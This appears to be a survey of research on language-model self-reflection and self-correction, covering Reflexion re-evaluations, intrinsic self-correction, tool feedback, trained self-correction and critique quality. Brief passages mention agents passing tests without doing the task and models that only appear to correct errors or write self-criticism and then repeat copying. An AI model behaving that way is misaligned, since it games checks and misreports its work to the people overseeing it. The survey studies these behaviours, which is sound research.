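| Agent | GPT-4 of April 2024 | Cost | GPT-4 of June 2023 | Cost |
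|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 | 86.5% | $2.94 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 | 88.8% | $3.95 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 | 90.6% | $3.88 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 | 80.2% | $8.29 |

Reflexion cost more than any of the simple alternatives and scored lower than all of them, including the plain model.

The published score of 91.0% was slightly above the best of the five new runs, which reached 90.9%. One reason is that Shinn and colleagues left out, without saying so, three problems that come without example tests. This can't explain the whole difference, because failing all three would have lowered the agent's score only to about 89%.

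The baseline score for GPT-4 alone also changed, from 80.1% in the original paper to 86.5% or 89.6% here, depending on the version. Prompts and model versions differed, and the increase is more than half the gain attributed to reflection.

The re-evaluation doesn't isolate the effect of the written reflection, however. The simple agents checked their programs against the correct examples in the problem description, while Reflexion relied on tests it had written itself, some of which were wrong. The prompts also differed. The table is therefore good evidence against using the full Reflexion agent on HumanEval, but weak evidence about whether reflection itself helps. Kapoor and colleagues say the question remains open and that reflection might help on harder programming tasks.

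Potamitis and Arora (2025) made a similar comparison in *Are Retrials All You Need?*, letting several methods retry failed problems until a fixed budget ran out. With GPT-4o-mini, plain chain-of-thought prompting did better than Reflexion for the same cost on HumanEval and HotPotQA. They concede that Reflexion was still improving on HumanEval and would have overtaken the simpler methods with a larger budget.

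Wang and colleagues compared Reflexion with self-consistency, which asks a model the same question many times and takes the most common answer. They allowed each method up to 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question. Self-consistency did better on four of the five datasets and about as well as Reflexion on the fifth, HotPotQA.

Mirzaei compared reflection with self-consistency on mathematics questions, using small models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights and forcing the agent to reflect three times. When both methods produced the same amount of text, reflection scored 4 to 10 points lower in all six settings, and the difference was statistically reliable in four. The agents received no feedback on whether their answers were right, whereas a household agent sees what its actions do and a programming agent can run its code. The result therefore applies to reflection without external feedback, which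 is harder than most of the tasks in the 2023 experiments.

### The same experiments with newer models

In *VRL-Bench*, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) revisited the ALFWorld and HotPotQA experiments, using GPT-4o-mini on 134 games and 100 questions. Both versions of the agent shared a first trial, so luck on that trial could not favor either one.

On ALFWorld, the agent completed 76 games in its first trial. After six trials, it had completed 102 with reflections and 100 without. Without reflections, it ended at about 75%, almost exactly as in 2023, but the advantage of reflection had shrunk from 22 percentage points to 1.5. The original agent had twelve trials, but this probably doesn't explain the difference, because the new agent with reflections stopped improving after its third trial.

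On HotPotQA, the agent answered 36 questions correctly on its first attempt. After five attempts, it had answered 49 with reflections and 50 without. Retrying without reflections therefore gained 14 questions, whereas the 2023 baselines gained none. It also gained more than GPT-4 did from reflecting in the original table, which was 12 questions.

Reflection and retrying solved similar numbers of ALFWorld games, but reflection solved 15 that retrying missed, and retrying solved 13 that reflection missed. Bai and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between applying the apparent lesson of a failure and trying something else. A reflection can point the agent to a useful correction, but it can also commit the agent to a mistaken explanation of the failure when a fresh attempt would have taken a different approach.

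The researchers also varied how often the agent saw its reflections. On ALFWorld, it completed the most games, 109, when the program hid them for a quarter of the later trials, although its lead over the agent that always saw them could be due to chance. In these runs, the agent repeated exactly the same failed actions 38% of the time without the reflections and 11% of the time with them. Exact repeats never succeeded, and most changed attempts also failed, so part of a reflection's value may be that it makes the agent do something different, whether or not the diagnosis is right.

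The null result on WebShop does not seem to hold for all newer models. Bai and colleagues gave three recent models six attempts at each of 100 requests. Compared with plain retries, reflection raised the success rate from 39% to 55% for GPT-5.4 nano and from 45% to 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but lowered it from 50% to 46% for GLM-4.7-FlashX. The 16-point gain is too large to be chance. It is also evidence against the explanation that Reflexion can't handle the exploration that shopping requires, at least for newer models.

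The best recent evidence for reflection comes from a harder programming task. In *DecompGym* (2026), agents write algorithms that break large optimisation problems into smaller ones, and a judge explains why it rejects a program. Retries succeeded 66% of the time (117 of 176) when the agent reflected, compared with 39% (110 of 281) when it started again from the original task. Agents that reflected solved as many problems in three attempts as the others did in ten.

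The advantage was greatest when the judge's explanation named the defect. After the judge had rejected an agent's method, the next attempt used an acceptable method in 42 of 44 cases with reflection and 40 of 101 without. But the reflecting agents also received their previous program and advice based on the judge's explanation, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of this extra information from the effect of reflecting. Results again depended on the model. Within three attempts, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 61 of 81 problems without reflection and 78 with it, while GPT-6 Luna solved 76 without and 75 with.

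Current models may also reflect without being told to. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026) tested a coding agent on 110 engineering simulations, with and without an instruction to reflect on its files before running them. The agent completed 106 in both cases. The proposed explanation is that the model already rereads and checks its work. That may be true, but the agent failed only four simulations without the instruction, which left little room for improvement, and the experiment tested reflection before a run rather than after a failure.

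### Where the benchmarks stand now

Researchers now use ALFWorld and WebShop to train agents' weights by reinforcement learning, the method that Reflexion set out to avoid. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026), for example, draws on 3,827 ALFWorld tasks. In *STAPO* (2026), a small model trained this way completes 92.2% of ALFWorld tasks and 69.0% of WebShop requests. Zhou and colleagues list a success rate of 59.6% for human experts on WebShop. The Reflexion agent's 97% on ALFWorld is higher than STAPO's 92.2%, but that figure includes success on any of up to twelve attempts in the same room.

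HumanEval scores now do little to distinguish one good agent from another. By April 2024, GPT-4 with a few retries failed only about 11 of the 164 problems. Many other benchmarks have the same problem. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 widely used ones. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that discusses the results, 29 showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the best models' scores are so close that the differences can approach measurement noise.

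The 40 questions in Leetcode Hard were useful because GPT-4 couldn't have seen them in training. They have now been public for about four years, so newer models have very probably seen them.

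## How the agent learns that it has failed

A Reflexion agent relies on its evaluator to decide when to reflect and when to stop. If the evaluator is wrong, the agent either submits an incorrect answer or starts revising a correct one. The table lists the main kinds of evaluator, roughly from most to least reliable.

| Signal | What the agent learns from it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle label | Whether the answer is right | Rarely exists outside a benchmark |
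| Real test results | Which input failed and what the program returned | Cover only the cases that someone thought of |
| Tool or search result | A fact, a computed value or an error message | The model has to ask the right question and interpret the reply |
| Fixed rule | That a known symptom has appeared, such as a repeated action | Misses other failures and can stop a slow but sound attempt |
| Self-written tests | Which expected result the program missed | The expected result may itself be wrong |
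| The model's own opinion | A full explanation, with a proposed repair | May share the misunderstanding that caused the error |

An oracle label is the most reliable signal of failure but the least detailed, while a model's evaluation can be the most detailed and entirely wrong. Real test results best combine reliability and detail, because the details come from running the program. But a wrong program can pass every test, and an agent may find a way to pass the tests without doing the task.

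### Tests the agent writes for itself

*Reflexion* reports how often the programming agent's own tests gave the wrong result. In the table below, the first column of percentages is out of the programs that passed the tests, and the second is out of those that failed.

| Benchmark | Passed but wrong | Failed but right | Agent's score compared with GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 1.4% | 40% | +10.9 points |
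| MBPP, Python | 16.3% | 59% | −3.0 points |
| HumanEval, Rust | 13% | 37% | +8.0 points |
| MBPP, Rust | 16% | 51% | +4.5 points |

Passing an incorrect program is usually worse than failing a correct one, because the run then ends and the agent submits the faulty code. If the tests fail a correct program, the agent gets another turn, and it may realise that the test was wrong and keep its code. Results on HumanEval in Python support this view, since the agent gained 11 points even though 40% of the programs that failed the tests were correct.

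On MBPP in Python, Reflexion scored lower than GPT-4 alone. Shinn and colleagues attribute this to wrong programs that passed the agent's own tests. These programs certainly limited what the agent could gain, because only about 84% of the programs that passed were right and GPT-4 alone already solved 80% of the problems.

Tests that pass incorrect programs can't explain why the agent did worse than GPT-4 alone. When an incorrect first program passes, the agent submits roughly what GPT-4 alone would have submitted. To score lower than GPT-4, the agent has to turn correct programs into incorrect ones, and this can only happen when the tests reject a correct program, because the agent only revises programs that fail. The Rust version of MBPP also had a 16% rate of wrong passes, and the agent did better than GPT-4 there.

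The other column probably explains the rest. Of the Python programs that failed the tests on MBPP, 59% were correct, so the agent's rewrites had to be correct more than 59% of the time to raise accuracy. If these percentages describe the agent's first programs, and those were as good as GPT-4's single attempts, then the tests failed about 16% of them, and revision lowered the share of correct programs in that group from 59% to about 40%. On HumanEval, the same arithmetic gives a rise from 40% to about 75%. The two kinds of error also make each other worse, because when an agent breaks a correct program, the tests may pass the broken version.

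### Asking the model to check its own reasoning

With no tests at all, the agent has only its own opinion, and in the Rust experiment this made its code worse. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, studied this situation, which they call intrinsic self-correction. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again after reading the review, for up to two rounds. The questions came from three sets:

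- GSM8K, school mathematics problems in words
- CommonSenseQA, multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge
- the 100 HotPotQA questions from the Reflexion experiments, without access to Wikipedia

In one condition, a program compared each answer with the correct one and ended the loop when they matched. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer.

| Model and task | First answer | With oracle label | No feedback, one round | No feedback, two rounds |
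|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotPotQA | 26% | 29% | 25% | 25% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49% | 59% | 49% | 43% |

Without the label, no score rose above that of the first answer. Llama-2, an open model, fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K. Three wordings of the request for a review, tested on Llama-2 and GPT-4-Turbo, changed the size of the loss, but none produced a gain.

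In one GSM8K problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that he spends $75 in 30 days. When asked to find problems with its answer, it reported a calculation mistake that did not exist.

Huang and colleagues object that the earlier experiments used the oracle label to decide when the agent should stop, which is the hardest part of the task. The agent therefore never changed a right answer, and its score could only rise. On CommonSenseQA, where each question has five options, an agent that guessed at random among the options it hadn't tried would fix half of its wrong answers in two rounds. That would raise its score from 75.8% to 87.9% without any reflection, compared with the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached with reflection.

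This objection applies to Reflexion's question-answering experiment, but not to its household games or programming tasks, which didn't use an answer key.

The losses follow from simple arithmetic. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, b the share of right answers that the model spoils, and c the share of wrong answers that it fixes. Reviewing then changes accuracy by

(1 − a)·c − a·b

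Before revising its answers, GPT-4 scored 95.5% on GSM8K, or about 21 right answers for every wrong one. If it then changed one in 21 of its right answers to a wrong one, that would cancel the gain from correcting every wrong answer.

A model can therefore lose accuracy even if it can partly tell wrong answers from right ones. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) challenged ten models with questions like the one in the title. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 points. Every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and only 10% of its right ones, but its accuracy still fell by 6 points because far more of its answers were right to begin with. Deference to the questioner probably explains part of the effect, because "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered accuracy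 three times as much as "Are you absolutely certain about that?"

A fair test also has to give each method the same number of model calls. Huang and colleagues made this comparison for multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers. On GSM8K, three copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0% after two rounds of debate, using nine responses in total. Taking the most common of nine independent answers reached 88.2%. They didn't make the same comparison for a model reviewing its own work, but a vote over three answers raised accuracy from 76.7% to 82.5%, while self-review lowered accuracy in a slightly later version of the same model.

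Some earlier gains from self-review came from a poor first prompt. In one of the Self-Refine tasks, the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the review made it clear that all of them were required. Huang and colleagues moved this requirement into the first prompt. The model then covered 81.8% of the concepts on its first attempt, and reviewing lowered this to 75.1%.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) found in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* that a second pass can help even when the model doesn't recognise what was wrong. An instruction to avoid stereotypes raised Mistral-7B's share of unbiased answers about age from 59% to 87%, and comments from a second model raised it to 99%. But for four of the six kinds of bias they examined, the model became worse at naming the stereotyped group after correcting itself, so the instruction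 had probably worked as a better prompt.

### Finding an error and fixing it

A model that reviews its work has to find the error and then fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested these abilities separately. They used 2,186 step-by-step solutions that PaLM 2, a Google model, wrote for problems such as word sorting, arithmetic and bracket matching. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution, except in the bracket problems, where a program did most of the marking. Five models then had to identify that step or report that there was none.

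GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% correct. The annotators had no special expertise, yet they agreed with one another almost perfectly. When the models had to check each step separately, they found more of the real errors but also reported more errors in flawless solutions. Results varied widely between tasks. GPT-4 scored 91% on problems about tracking objects that people swap, but never more than 45% on arithmetic or word sorting.

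To test whether PaLM 2 could correct its mistakes, the researchers gave it the location of the first wrong step in its own solution. The model generated new versions of that step until one differed from the original, then continued from there. This corrected between 18% and 44% of wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when the model redid a randomly chosen step.

"Can correct them" overstates this result, since most wrong answers stayed wrong. The model also only continued differently from the right place, without ever explaining the error.

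In simulations, an error-finder had to be right about 60% to 70% of the time on most of the tasks before the gains clearly outweighed the losses. Tyen and colleagues also trained a small model to find errors on four of the tasks and tested it on the fifth. It beat the much larger PaLM 2 in four cases out of five but was never right more than 38% of the time.

According to *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), most models miss errors in their own output that they catch when the same errors are presented as someone else's work. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the error makes them more likely to correct it, so they have some ability to correct themselves that they don't normally use. A simple precaution would be to present the attempt to the evaluator as another agent's work.

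### Feedback from tools

A tool can provide a check that doesn't depend on the model's opinion. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) had models check their answers with a Google search or by running a program, write a critique based on the results, and revise. It came out five months before the paper by Huang and colleagues, although it reads like a reply to it. The table gives the results for ChatGPT. AmbigNQ and TriviaQA are sets of factual questions, and TabMWP contains mathematics problems about tables. For the two mathematics sets, the model wrote programs to compute the answers.

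| Task | First answer | Revised without tool | Revised with tool | Revised with tool, wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 51.8% | 55.2% | 62.0% | 69.6% |
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.1% | 80.9% |
| HotPotQA | 32.7% | 33.1% | 40.3% | 44.3% |
| GSM8K | 72.5% | 77.0% | 78.2% | 83.9% |
| TabMWP | 75.0% | 87.0% | 89.0% | 94.0% |

Search produced most of the gain on factual questions. On HotPotQA, revision without search added less than half a point. In mathematics, the model made most of its gain without running the program. This conflicts with the loss Huang and colleagues found on GSM8K, perhaps because the model here was revising a program and had seen worked examples of good critiques.

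The older model text-davinci-003 lost 1.8 points on GSM8K when it revised its answers without the tool. On SVAMP, another set of math problems, it lost 3.3 points even with the tool, so outside feedback does not guarantee improvement.

The last column shows the scores ChatGPT would get if an oracle label kept it from changing right answers. They are 4 to 8 points higher than those in the column before it. Even with search results or program output, ChatGPT still changed right answers to wrong ones or missed chances to fix wrong ones.

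Gou and colleagues also used feedback from Perspective, a service that scores text for toxicity, to make a model's text less offensive. The share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 19% to 4% with this feedback, but rose to 22% when the model scored its own text instead. Perspective also provided the final scores, so this experiment mainly shows that a model can lower a score when it is told the score.

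### The generation-verification gap

A model can also gain from judging its own answers if judging is easier than producing them. For people, checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving one. Researchers call this difference in difficulty the generation-verification gap.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it as follows. A model f produces many answers to each question. A model g, which may be the same model, gives each answer a score û_g. A rule w converts the scores into weights, for example 1 for answers above a threshold and 0 for the rest. If J is the average quality of a set of answers, then

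gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

where f[w(û_g)] means f's answers after weighting. If the judge simply keeps or discards each answer, the gap is the accuracy of the answers it keeps minus the accuracy of all the answers.

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, then judges them and keeps 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. It keeps 54 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so 69% of the kept answers are right, a gap of 9 points over the original 60%. If it had also kept 90% of the wrong answers, the gap would be zero.

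To help choose among answers, a judge only has to favour right answers over wrong ones. This is a weaker requirement than the one people often give, that judging must be more reliable than producing. A Reflexion agent also replaces the attempts it rejects, so it gains only if the replacements are right more often than the rejected attempts were, which was probably not the case on MBPP in Python.

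Song and colleagues found a gap of less than one point on factual questions for four Qwen-2 models, although the largest model answered 41% of the questions correctly. A model that hasn't learned a fact has little basis for recognising the correct answer.

On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models gained accuracy by checking their answers and keeping those that passed. For one with 72 billion weights, accuracy was 9% across all its answers and 26% across those it kept. A check that is simple in principle can therefore still be too hard for a particular model. When one model judged another, the gain grew with the size of the judge and shrank with the size of the model that produced the answers, probably because a stronger model's errors are harder to spot.

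The researchers also trained models repeatedly on the answers they had kept. The gap nearly disappeared within two or three rounds, and the answers became less varied. These experiments changed the models' weights, but a Reflexion agent without external feedback has a similar problem, because no new information enters its loop.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) gives a second definition. A verifier picks one answer from n attempts, and a gap exists if its pick is right more often than a single attempt:

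Acc_ver(θ, n) > Acc_gen(θ)

The verifier can be a majority vote among a model's answers to the same question, which lets the model check itself without having to judge its answers. When the answers disagree, at least some of them must be wrong. A review of a single answer can't use that evidence, which may be why voting is so hard to beat.

### Training a model to correct itself

Developers can also train a model to correct itself. This changes the weights, so it isn't part of the Reflexion loop, but it affects how well a loop built on that model can work.

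Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, first fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on examples of successful corrections. This failed for two reasons. The model learned to correct the errors in its training examples, but after training it made different ones. It also tended to give its best answer first and then barely change it.

Their own method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning in two stages. The first stage rewards a good second answer while keeping the first answer close to what the original model would have written. This stops the model from simply repeating itself. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

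bonus = α · (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number. The bonus is α when the model corrects a wrong answer, −α when it changes a right answer to a wrong one, and 0 when correctness doesn't change. Calculating these rewards during training requires an answer key or real tests, but the finished model corrects itself without either.

The table shows results on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and on HumanEval, where the researchers trained Gemini 1.0 Pro instead. The last two columns are shares of all problems.

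| Test | First answer | Second answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| MATH, after training | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| HumanEval, before training | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| HumanEval, after training | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

On MATH, the model improved mainly by changing far fewer correct answers to wrong ones. It corrected only slightly more wrong answers than before. On HumanEval, it also became much better at repairing its code.

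SCoRe did better than plain voting with the same amount of compute. Voting over 32 solutions per MATH problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points. When the model instead wrote 16 solutions, corrected each one once and then voted, accuracy rose by 10.5 points.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write a long chain of thought before they answer, in which they often review their work. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied how much this review helps. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight such models. In each solution, they found where the model first reached an answer and counted everything after that as reflection.

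Over 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points and took up 17% to 48% of the text. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

Kang and colleagues then trained ordinary models on solutions with either one or six candidate answers. The models trained on more reflection were about 4 points more accurate. Almost all of this gain came from better first answers, and later corrections added only 0.3 points.

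Their measure does not count errors that a model catches before its first answer. Experiments with planted errors suggest that this happens often. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3-4B, openly recovered from 43% of the errors planted in its reasoning on GSM8K and 82% of those on harder problems. R1 models openly corrected fewer than 6% on GSM8K, but in 55% to 78% of cases they gave the right final answer with the error still in their reasoning. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) also finds both open and silent recovery in models without special training for reasoning.

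A planted error may be easier to notice than one the model made by itself, so these rates are probably too optimistic for ordinary use. Silent recovery also makes it harder for an agent to learn from its own trajectories, because the written record doesn't show how the model got past the error.

### Which conclusions from 2023 still hold

Some newer models can now correct their reasoning without external feedback. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five recent models to revise their answers without any feedback. One task was to find true and false values that satisfy a logical formula, where an answer is hard to find but easy to check. All five models improved on this task. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 76% to 94%, and no model changed more than about 2% of its answers from right to wrong. Gains were smaller on a set of difficult reasoning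 tasks, where Gemini 3 Pro rose from 80.9% to 82.3% on the questions without answer options.

A higher score doesn't always mean that the model judged its answers well. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy rose from 13.5% to 20.0%, even though it changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 17% of its wrong answers. Its accuracy rose because it had so few right answers to begin with. At the same rates, a model that started at 80% would fall to 33%.

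Huang and colleagues' explanation for their results has therefore held up better than the claim in their title. They argued that a model that can't tell right answers from wrong ones will change too many right answers to wrong ones. Stav and colleagues found the largest gains on tasks where answers were easy to check. In Codenames, a word game without a single correct move, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in 99% of turns and scored worse.

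The objection to oracle labels still holds, because it concerns experimental design and applies to any model. External feedback is also still safer, especially for facts, because a model can't check a claim against knowledge it doesn't have.

It is less clear whether self-review is worth the resources it uses. Stav and colleagues didn't compare it with voting. Mirzaei found that voting worked better for small models, while Kumar and colleagues found that self-correction worked better after special training.

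The finding that models can fix an error once they know where it is may not hold equally for stronger models. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models such as GPT-3.5 corrected their errors without feedback 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model. It proposes that stronger models make fewer shallow errors, so their remaining errors are harder to correct. If so, stronger models won't necessarily gain more from reviewing their own work.

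## What makes a written critique useful

After detecting a failure, an agent still has to find the cause. A failed test or an error message shows where the problem appeared, which may be many steps after the original mistake.

### Finding the step that mattered

Credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions decided an outcome, is hard for people too. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, studied 184 failures of systems in which several language agents work on a question together. They define the decisive error with a thought experiment. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the trajectory τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Now replace the action at step t with a correct one, keep everything before it, and adjust the later actions so that they are correct too. Call the result τ^(t). Step t is decisive if

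Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(t)) = 0

If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts.

Taken literally, this definition can select a harmless early mistake, because the later actions are corrected too. Annotators therefore had to judge how serious each mistake was. Three specialists in AI agents spent a total of 84 hours on the labels and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

The best automatic method in that study found 14.2% of the decisive steps. Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra found the step in 33 of 63 short logs (52%), which average 9 steps. On long logs, which average 29 steps, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 11 of 28 (39%). With so few logs, small differences between the top models mean little. Real runs can also be much longer. *Can Failed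 Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes trajectories with hundreds of steps in which one early decision causes the failure.

Small models may hold more information about a failure than their answers show. Zheng and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the internal activations of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights as it processed the logs. The probe picked the right step in 48% of short logs, while the model named it in 13%. However, the probe learned from labelled failures, so it may partly have learned where errors usually occur in this collection.

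### One bug, three notes

Suppose an agent has to write a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. Its program sorts the list and returns the second item from the end. For [4, 1, 3] this correctly gives 3. For [5, 3, 5] it gives 5 instead of 3, because the sorted list is [3, 5, 5]. The table shows three possible notes and how each affects the next attempt.

| Note | Change to the program | Result for [5, 3, 5] | Result for [4, 1, 3] |
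|---|---|---|---|
| "Some inputs give wrong results. Handle edge cases carefully." | Checks for lists with fewer than two numbers | 5 (wrong) | 3 (right) |
| "The largest number can appear twice. Remove duplicates before sorting." | Removes duplicates first | 3 (right) | 3 (right) |
| "The index is off by one. Return the third item from the end." | Returns the third item from the end | 3 (right) | 1 (wrong) |

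The vague note would fit almost any faulty program, so the agent can't use it to decide what to change. The false note is as specific as the correct one, and following it even makes the program pass the test it had failed. If the agent has no other test, it submits a program that is now wrong for most lists, and its diagnosis appears to be confirmed. If it also runs the second test, the program fails, and the agent has to reflect again with a false explanation in its memory.

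Vague notes like the first one occur in practice. In one of the HumanEval problems that Dixit and colleagues examined, the agent had to find where a polynomial equals zero by repeatedly halving an interval. In nine reflections in a row, the agent blamed the failure on not updating the ends of the interval, without identifying the input that made the program run forever. The researchers then added the failing test and the type of error to the reflection prompt for this problem and three others like it. Every reflection after that mentioned the error, but the agent still solved only two of the four problems. On the polynomial problem, it described the error accurately but again failed to produce a working algorithm.

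### Better critics for the same programmer

Measuring how much the critique matters requires changing the critic while keeping the same model to act on the advice. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) does this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the open model Code Llama, using HumanEval and a harder collection, APPS. When a program failed its tests, a feedback model read the program and the error message and wrote an explanation of the failure. The original model then wrote a repair.

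They compared this with writing the same total number of programs from scratch.

When GPT-4 critiqued and repaired its own programs on APPS, starting with more programs helped more than repairing each one more times. Ten initial programs with one repair each succeeded 1.05 times as often as 20 independent programs. Two initial programs with ten repairs each succeeded 0.97 times as often as 22 independent programs.

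GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing from its own critiques on the APPS coding benchmark. With critiques from GPT-4, it did better than with either independent sampling or self-repair at every budget. The budget counts only generated programs, so it leaves out the cost of GPT-4's critiques. The result shows that better critiques help, but not that using GPT-4 only for critiques is cheaper than using it for the whole task.

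To compare GPT-4's critiques with people's, the researchers recruited 16 participants. They collected two human critiques and two GPT-4 critiques for each of 40 faulty programs GPT-4 had written. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each critique. The table shows how often the repairs passed the tests.

| Difficulty of the problem | GPT-4's critiques | People's critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
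| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 critiques to be clearly inaccurate, compared with 7 of 80 human critiques. People said they were unsure in seven critiques, and GPT-4 never did. Only two of the human critiques contained code beyond single expressions, so GPT-4 wasn't simply copying a finished repair from them.

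People also suggested a different overall approach slightly more often than GPT-4 did, in 23 critiques compared with 18. Such a suggestion provides part of the solution, so a critique can help either because it explains the failure or because it contains a better method. This experiment doesn't separate the two.

### Explanation or hint

The same ambiguity affects an experiment that varied the content of the critique. *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (Renze and Guven, 2024) tested nine models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from ten exams. After each wrong answer, the model saw the correct one and wrote several kinds of reflection. A program blanked out the letters and wording of the answer options in these reflections, and the model retried the question with one kind of reflection in its context. GPT-4 got 214 questions wrong on its first attempt.

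| What GPT-4 read before trying again | Wrong answers fixed, of 214 | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only that its answer was wrong | 41 | 82.7% |
| Keywords for the type of error | 46 | 83.2% |
| General advice | 54 | 84.0% |
| A list of instructions | 63 | 84.9% |
| An explanation of the error | 90 | 87.6% |
| A worked solution | 139 | 92.5% |
| All of these together | 146 | 93.2% |
| All of these, with the answers visible | 185 | 97.1% |

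Renze and Guven suggest that a bare retry may help because the model takes more care the second time, but chance is a simpler explanation. The questions have four or five options, so random guessing would have corrected between 43 and 54 of the wrong answers. As in other experiments with oracle labels, only wrong answers were retried, so the scores couldn't fall.

An explanation fixed more than twice as many answers as a bare retry. But GPT-4 was given the correct answer when it wrote the explanation, and an explanation of why B is wrong can easily point to C. A worked solution with its last line blanked out gives away even more. The table's order roughly follows how much each text reveals about the answer.

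The benefit also varied between models. Llama 2 70B scored 48.1% after a bare retry and 65.5% after an explanation, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.3% and 81.2%, respectively.

### Good feedback that goes unused

A correct critique is useless if the model doesn't act on it. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models act on feedback under nearly ideal conditions. When a solver model answered a question incorrectly, GPT-4.1 mini received the correct answer, plus a full solution where one existed, and wrote feedback. A filter masked the final answer in that feedback. The solver then tried again, up to ten times, with all its earlier attempts and feedback in its context.

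With detailed feedback, Llama-4-Maverick scored 73.3% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. That was 26.7 points higher, or eight more problems solved, than when it was told only that its answers were wrong.

Even so, every solver levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the sound feedback. On AIME, even the best models ended 15 to 25 points short. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. Another model, o4-mini, classified the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still made after ten rounds. It attributed 63% to 100% of them to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback, depending on the task and on whether Claude used extended thinking, and most of the rest to faulty feedback.

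The researchers tested possible causes and ruled out most of them. Solvers that were more confident in their first answers improved no less than the others. Neither familiar subject matter nor the length of the required reasoning predicted the problem, and different models got stuck on different questions. On multiple-choice questions, solvers often kept returning to one or two options that had already been identified as wrong. Generating 25 answers and discarding those already tried helped, but didn't close the gap.

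Jiang and colleagues call a model's failure to use advice "feedback resistance". In some cases the model probably can't use the advice, although the term suggests that it could. On a multiplication task with deliberately altered rules, no solver got more than 20% right after ten rounds, and weak arithmetic seems a likelier reason than resistance to feedback.

Other studies found models that appear to accept criticism without benefiting from it. *FoE* (2026) reports that reasoning models told about an error may correct it, refuse to correct it, or only appear to correct it. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), models that had copied existing material and been warned about it often wrote fluent self-criticism and then copied again.

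### Real causes and plausible ones

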